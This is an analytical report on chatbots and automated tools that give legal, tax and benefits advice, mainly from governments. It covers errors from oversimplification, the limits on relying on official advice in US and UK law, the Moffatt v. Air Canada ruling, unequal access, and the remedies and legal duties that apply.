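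Blank and Osofsky found that the answers still departed from the law because they simplified it. They call this "simplexity", which means presenting complicated law as if it were simple without changing the law itself. One of their examples is the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which asks a series of fixed questions and then gives an answer. It may tell a car salesman who asks about the cost of a business degree that he can deduct the tuition from his taxable income. But the IRS has often challenged such deductions, and has won some of the cases and lost others.

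A simplification can also make people pay too much tax. In another example, the parents of a student swimmer ask whether her sports scholarship is taxable. The tool asks whether the scholarship is payment for services. They answer yes because she has to take part in competitions and fundraising, and the tool tells them the scholarship is taxable. IRS rulings exempt many sports scholarships, but the tool doesn't ask about the terms that determine whether a scholarship is exempt.

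If the salesman's deduction is wrong, an audit may find it, and he will owe the tax and perhaps a penalty. If the parents pay tax they don't owe, the IRS has no reason to contact them, so they probably never find out. People with a tax adviser are protected in both cases. The adviser knows that the law on degrees is unsettled, can look up the scholarship ruling, and can write an opinion that helps the client avoid penalties.

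Blank and Osofsky argue that automated guidance creates two tiers of access to law. People with money use the law itself, while everyone else uses a summary that the government isn't bound by. The more personal and confident the summary sounds, the less likely a user is to look further.

Blank and Osofsky's argument about the tools is convincing, but they didn't interview users, so they don't show how many follow the simplified answers or how much they lose. They also accept that every alternative has drawbacks. The main IRS guide for individuals runs to hundreds of pages, and employees who answer the phone simplify too.

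Unlike the tax assistant, a chatbot that uses a large language model could ask about the scholarship's terms and link to the ruling. But it could also invent a rule, and LITRG's test of GOV.UK Chat with a question about a house given to a sister shows that this kind of chatbot can leave the user with a tax bill too.

### When a person may rely on official advice

US courts rarely hold the federal government to its staff's mistakes. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Navy staff told him a rule that Congress had already changed. He took on extra work, earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out only what Congress has authorised. Someone who relied on a chatbot's outdated benefit rule would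 have the same problem.

Tax law is equally strict. According to Blank and Osofsky, the Interactive Tax Assistant's answers don't bind the IRS. Taxpayers also can't use them to show a "reasonable basis" for a claim, a common defence against penalties, because the regulations list the sources that qualify and the tool isn't one of them. Another law cancels penalties caused by incorrect written advice from IRS staff in reply to a written question, but the tool displays a notice that its answers aren't "written advice".

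In October 2021 the IRS relaxed its position a little, announcing that taxpayers who rely reasonably and in good faith on its published FAQ answers won't face a penalty for doing so, although they still owe the tax. It also promised to keep dated copies of old versions of some of these answers. A conversation with a chatbot is not a published answer of this kind.

British courts give people somewhat more protection. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a court can stop a public body from going back on what it told someone if that would be unfair. The test, from a 1989 tax case, is that the statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". In *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), the Supreme Court accepted that published guidance could bind HMRC, but the taxpayer lost because most of the judges thought the booklet he had relied on didn't promise what he claimed. In 2023,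 the High Court ruled that the government could not recover about £8,600 in overpaid Universal Credit from a claimant known as K, after officials had wrongly assured her she was entitled to it.

Nobody seems to have tested this doctrine on GOV.UK Chat. A user would struggle, because the app warns that answers may be wrong and reminds people to check them, and a court would probably treat that as a relevant qualification. The page behind the answer has no such warning, so a person who opened the link and followed a clear but mistaken page would have a stronger case than one who followed a chatbot that misreported a correct page. People who can read the source are therefore better protected legally, as well as better able to spot errors.

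Users who can't win in court can complain to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, usually through their MP. The ombudsman can recommend compensation for bad advice but can't force a department to pay it.

### Companies and their chatbots

A private company has less protection. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers couldn't claim the discount after they had travelled. Moffatt flew at full price, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

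In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The airline had argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the page the chatbot linked to, since a customer has no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

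That second point matters most for policy chatbots, because many operators rely on links as a safeguard. But the decision has limited force, because the tribunal handles small claims and its rulings don't bind other courts. The chatbot also seems to have given no warning like the ones on MyCity and GOV.UK Chat.

Later rulings on false statements by AI mostly concern defamation, and courts have reached different results. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a radio host's claim over a false accusation ChatGPT had written, partly because the program had warned its user that it could be wrong. The same year, a court in Hamburg temporarily barred xAI from repeating a false claim that its chatbot Grok had made about a campaign group, and treated the chatbot's statement as the company's own. Neither case involved a customer who had asked for advice, so *Moffatt*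 is still the closest guide.

Five months after the MyCity launch, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and said, "That can't happen to government." He meant that a government can't risk losing the public's trust. His remark also roughly describes U.S. law, under which a city or federal agency is much less likely than an airline to have to pay for a wrong answer.

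### People the chatbot doesn't reach

GOV.UK Chat's users need a smartphone and an account with One Login, the government's sign-in system. The app had 563,000 registered users at the formal launch in May 2026, according to Civil Service World, which is about 1% of British adults. That number will grow, but some people can't use the app. About 6% of adults had no internet access at home in 2024, according to the communications regulator Ofcom, and the share is much higher among people over 75.

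Disability can be a barrier even for people who are online. In New York, the Comptroller's auditors got no useful answer when they asked about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old", but got a detailed one when they wrote "5 year old kid". Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the result. The auditors warned that this sensitivity to wording could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

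Other people may stay away because they don't want the government to have a record of their questions. DSIT says that GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for 12 months, and that authorised team members can read them. The filter for email addresses and card numbers wouldn't catch a sentence such as "I overstayed my visa, can my son still go to school?", so the system would probably store it. The Government Digital Service keeps conversations separate from names, which reduces the danger, but this will reassure worried users only if they know about it and believe it.

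New York promised to delete most chatbot data within 30 days. But New York Focus' *How Eric Adams's MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark* (2025) reports that some of the portal's contractors had faced allegations of selling data to firms that work for federal immigration enforcement. The allegations weren't about MyCity data, but an undocumented shop worker might still reasonably avoid the chatbot.

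There is no good count of how many people avoid chatbots because of such fears. The nearest evidence comes from a 2018 survey by the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. About one in seven adults in immigrant families said they or a relative had avoided a public benefit for fear of harming a future green card application. Many of them weren't subject to the rule they were worried about. Asking a chatbot is a smaller step than claiming a benefit, but the same people have reason to hesitate.

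These exclusions do much more harm if the government closes other channels. In March 2024 HMRC announced that it would shut its Self Assessment helpline for about half of every year and direct callers to its online services. It dropped the plan within a day or so, after an outcry. The government expects GOV.UK Chat to have the opposite effect by freeing staff to handle complex cases.

Whether cutting phone staff leaves callers without help depends on how many calls the chatbot replaces. Suppose a phone line takes 100,000 calls a day, and a department expects the chatbot to handle half of them, so it keeps enough staff for 50,000. If only 30,000 callers switch, the line still gets 70,000 calls and 20,000 go unanswered. The people still calling will include most of those who can't use the app. Blank and Osofsky found that high use of a tool doesn't guarantee fewer calls, since some officials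 were disappointed that theirs hadn't reduced questions elsewhere in the agency. A department could avoid the problem by cutting phone staff only after calls have fallen.

### The case for an imperfect chatbot

Many people already get poor service from existing channels. In 2021 IRS staff answered only 11% of calls, and callers who got through waited about 20 minutes on average. *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*, by Code for America, a nonprofit that builds digital public services, describes people looking for help on public transport, at the playground with their children or in breaks between jobs. The organisation argues that a chatbot helps people who can't spend an hour on hold or visit an office during the working day. These people often have no professional adviser.

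The earlier estimate for GOV.UK Chat, of about 79 accurate answers and 9 wrong or incomplete ones per 100 in-scope questions, gives a rough way to weigh this. Compare the chatbot with a phone line that answers 11 calls in 100 and is always right. If a right answer is worth b and a wrong one costs c, the chatbot does more good overall when

79 × b − 9 × c > 11 × b

This holds as long as c is less than about 7.6 times b. If the phone line answered 60% of calls, the limit would fall to about 2.1 times b, so the chatbot's advantage depends heavily on how bad the phone service is. The comparison leaves out callers who try again and counts every incomplete answer as wrong.

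The test also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A chatbot could pass because it saves thousands of owners a phone call, even if its few wrong answers cost waiters their tips. When a question concerns the rights of someone other than the person asking, such as a tenant or an employee, an operator has good reason to require a much higher chance of being right before the chatbot answers.

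### Remedies and who has adopted them

Handing users over to staff works only if the staff can resolve their problem. Otherwise, users are referred elsewhere and have to queue again. New York State tried a handover with Wanda, the virtual assistant for WIC, a food programme for pregnant women and young children. Nearly half of Wanda's users thought that they were starting an application. Code for America worked with the state to add live chat with a person, but the state's staff couldn't open the records that local agencies hold, and often had to refer people to those agencies. The state decided to improve Wanda and the website instead.

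Of the possible remedies, agencies have most neglected correcting past answers. None of the federal agencies that Blank and Osofsky interviewed published an archive of its tool's past answers, and none seemed to plan one. Blank and Osofsky recommended an archive with explanations of changes, an effective date on every statement and a written record that users can download. In 2022 the Administrative Conference adopted 20 recommendations based on their study, but agencies don't have to follow them.

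Telling affected users directly would help them more than an archive. GOV.UK Chat keeps its answers for 12 months, so staff could search for every answer based on a faulty page. But because it stores conversations apart from people's identities, they may not be able to tell who received those answers. This separation protects the person with the visa question, but it would also stop the government from warning someone about a wrong deadline. Showing a correction in the app when the user next opens it might avoid this conflict.

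**Published records** are more common. DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat names the models, describes the filters and lists the known risks. It also states that there is no appeals process, because the chatbot makes no decisions. That is correct in law, but it does not help someone who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer. The record does not list errors found since release. New York City's weekly reports on its chatbot's mistakes became public only through the audit.

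Testing by affected groups starts with knowing who uses a tool. Blank and Osofsky urged agencies to study their users by characteristics such as race, income, education and disability. Code for America drew on users' experience when it designed a chatbot for Maryland families applying for summer food benefits, and its checklist favours the words clients use over an agency's terms. Los Angeles avoided much of the risk with chatbots that, its chief information officer told Offenhartz, draw on closely curated content and don't use large language models.

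### Legal duties in late 2026

The main duties on public bodies concern accessibility and honesty about their use of AI. Accessibility laws usually refer to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard that covers, for example, whether a page works with a blind person's screen reader.

| | Accessibility | Languages | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Public bodies' websites and apps must meet WCAG 2.2 at level AA, and the Equality Act requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people | Duties for Welsh and some other native languages, but no general duty to translate | Central departments must publish a record of AI tools that deal with the public, under government policy rather than statute |
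| United States | The Americans with Disabilities Act requires effective communication, and a 2024 rule phases in WCAG 2.1 at level AA for state and local governments | Federally funded services may not discriminate by national origin, and New York City requires its agencies to translate common documents into ten languages | No general federal duty, but California requires state agencies to label AI-written messages about services and explain how to reach a person |
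| European Union | Public bodies' websites and apps must meet a common standard based on WCAG | Each country decides | Since August 2026, people must learn that they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious |

California's law comes closest to requiring agencies to offer a handover to a person, but an agency can comply by giving contact details for an office that rarely answers. Federal protection for people in the United States who speak little English weakened in March 2025, when President Trump revoked an order from 2000 that had required federal agencies to plan how to serve them.

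An app can meet the WCAG accessibility standard and still fail a disabled user, because WCAG covers the interface much more than the answers. The New York chatbot's trouble with "kid 5 year old" would probably not have counted as a breach of the standard. The disclosure rules in the table also provide no compensation for wrong answers.

Enforcement also depends on governments knowing which AI tools they run. A 2023 state audit criticised New York City agencies' "ad hoc" approaches to AI. Three years later the city had only partly carried out the auditors' recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reports that, as of April 2026, the city was still developing its process for assessing AI risks and agencies weren't clearly reporting which AI tools they used.
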